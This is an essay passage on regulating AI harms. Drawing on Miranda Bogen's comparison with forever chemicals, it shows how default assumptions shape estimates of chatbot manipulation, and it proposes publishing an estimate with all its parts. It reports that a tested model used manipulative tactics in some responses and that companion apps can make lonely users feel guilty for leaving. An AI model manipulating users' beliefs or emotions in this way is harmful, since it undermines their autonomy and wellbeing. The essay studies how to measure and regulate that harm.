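In *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, Miranda Bogen draws on environmental regulation to argue that whoever controls the default assumptions controls the conclusion, without ever having to make an openly political claim.

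Bogen's main example is radiation, for which US regulators have used the linear no-threshold assumption for decades. In 2021, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected petitions to abandon it. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the commission to reconsider the assumption and to adopt threshold-based limits within 18 months, as part of a plan to expand nuclear power. According to Bogen, the order cited no supporting evidence. Changing the default would allow looser limits without anyone having to argue that more cancer cases are acceptable.

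Estimates of manipulation offer similar opportunities. The estimate of 28,000 belief flips depends on dividing the laboratory result by 5 to allow for everyday conditions. An assessor who skips this adjustment and assumes that only 5% of people would have changed their minds without reading anything gets 407,000 from the same conversations, 14 times as many. A company would have an obvious reason to prefer the assumptions that give the lower estimate, and a campaigner those that give the higher one.

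This is a strong argument against publishing a bare number, but a profile also has choices built into it. Someone chose which eight tactics to count, what the control group would read and how far a person had to move to count as a flip. A combined estimate adds more, such as how to adjust for everyday use and how much weight to give each harm. Those choices can do more damage if nobody sees them, and writing them down makes them easier to challenge.

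Bogen also presents two older criticisms from the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, who argued that risk assessment moves a political fight into a technical framework and that ever finer calculations can become a permanent excuse for delay. The warning about delay is fair for manipulation, because the severity of harm could take years to measure. A regulator does not need an estimate of total harm before objecting to a companion app that makes lonely users feel guilty for leaving. But when two remedies compete for the same money, someone still has to judge which would prevent more harm.

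Peter Sandman, an expert on risk communication, defined risk as hazard plus outrage, where outrage is the public's sense of what is unacceptable. He warned that experts who ignore outrage end up discrediting their own calculations. Some of the outrage about manipulative chatbots may be a response to process harm, which an estimate of outcomes leaves out. But outrage is a poor measure of how large a harm is, and Bogen accepts that it can draw resources away from well-documented harms that few people worry about.

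Bogen also acknowledges limits to the comparison with environmental regulation. Regulators face a fairly limited set of chemicals, but new AI models keep appearing, and small changes to a model can alter its safety. Restricting a system that produces text also raises questions of free expression that do not arise for industrial chemicals. The point about defaults holds despite these differences. Frequent new models may even strengthen it, because assessors with little time for each one are more likely to reuse existing assumptions.

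### Publishing the estimate with its parts

A middle course is to publish one estimate together with everything needed to recalculate it. For the policy experiments under non-explicit steering, a short version might look like this:

| Item | What the assessor would publish |
|---|---|
| Estimate | 28,000 additional belief flips per million opposed users |
| Range | 5,200 to 156,000, if the adjustments for everyday use and for longer use are each uncertain by a factor of three and the adjustment between countries by a factor of two |
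| Efficacy | 14.2 percentage points more flips than in the control group, with a margin of error of about 6 points |
| Baseline | Cards that argue for one side |
| Propensity | Tactics in 8.8% of responses, or about 5% to 7.5% after correcting for false alarms |
| Reach | Not included, because the number of opposed users who have such conversations is unknown |
| Most influential assumption | The effect is five times smaller in everyday use |
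| Left out | Severity, process harm, effects on people who never used the chatbot |

Someone who rejects the factor of 5 can replace it and recalculate the estimate within seconds. If the developer changes the model, evaluators can repeat the affected measurements and keep the rest. The table includes the tactic rate, which is not used in the estimate, because it shows how often the model attempts manipulation, whether or not it succeeds. The estimate counts changed beliefs because nobody has measured how many of these changes harm anyone. Calling the result "28,000 people harmed" would therefore add an untested assumption.

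The main weakness of this approach is that people may quote the first row and ignore the others, just as risk managers have generally ignored the uncertainty in reference doses. A regulator could prevent this by building the range into the rule, for example by requiring 95% confidence that a model stays below the limit. A company would then have a reason to pay for better measurements, because it could pass with the same central estimate if the range were narrower.

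Someone also has to choose the assumptions, even if they are published. A regulator could set a standard baseline and standard adjustments before anyone knows which models they would favour, and require every developer to report the result. Developers could add a second estimate based on their own assumptions, with reasons for each change. The standard estimates would allow comparisons between companies, and reviewers could look first at cases where a developer's two estimates differ widely.

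For some risks, even a wide range would be misleading. The best available experiment puts no upper limit on the adjustment from laboratory to everyday use. The range in the table is finite because the assessor assumed limits on the uncertainty in that adjustment and in the adjustments for differences between countries and for longer use. When such assumptions have little support, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative recommends describing scenarios instead of giving a range. An assessor could report how many beliefs would change if the everyday effect were zero, a fifth of the laboratory effect or equal to it, without claiming to know how likely each case is.
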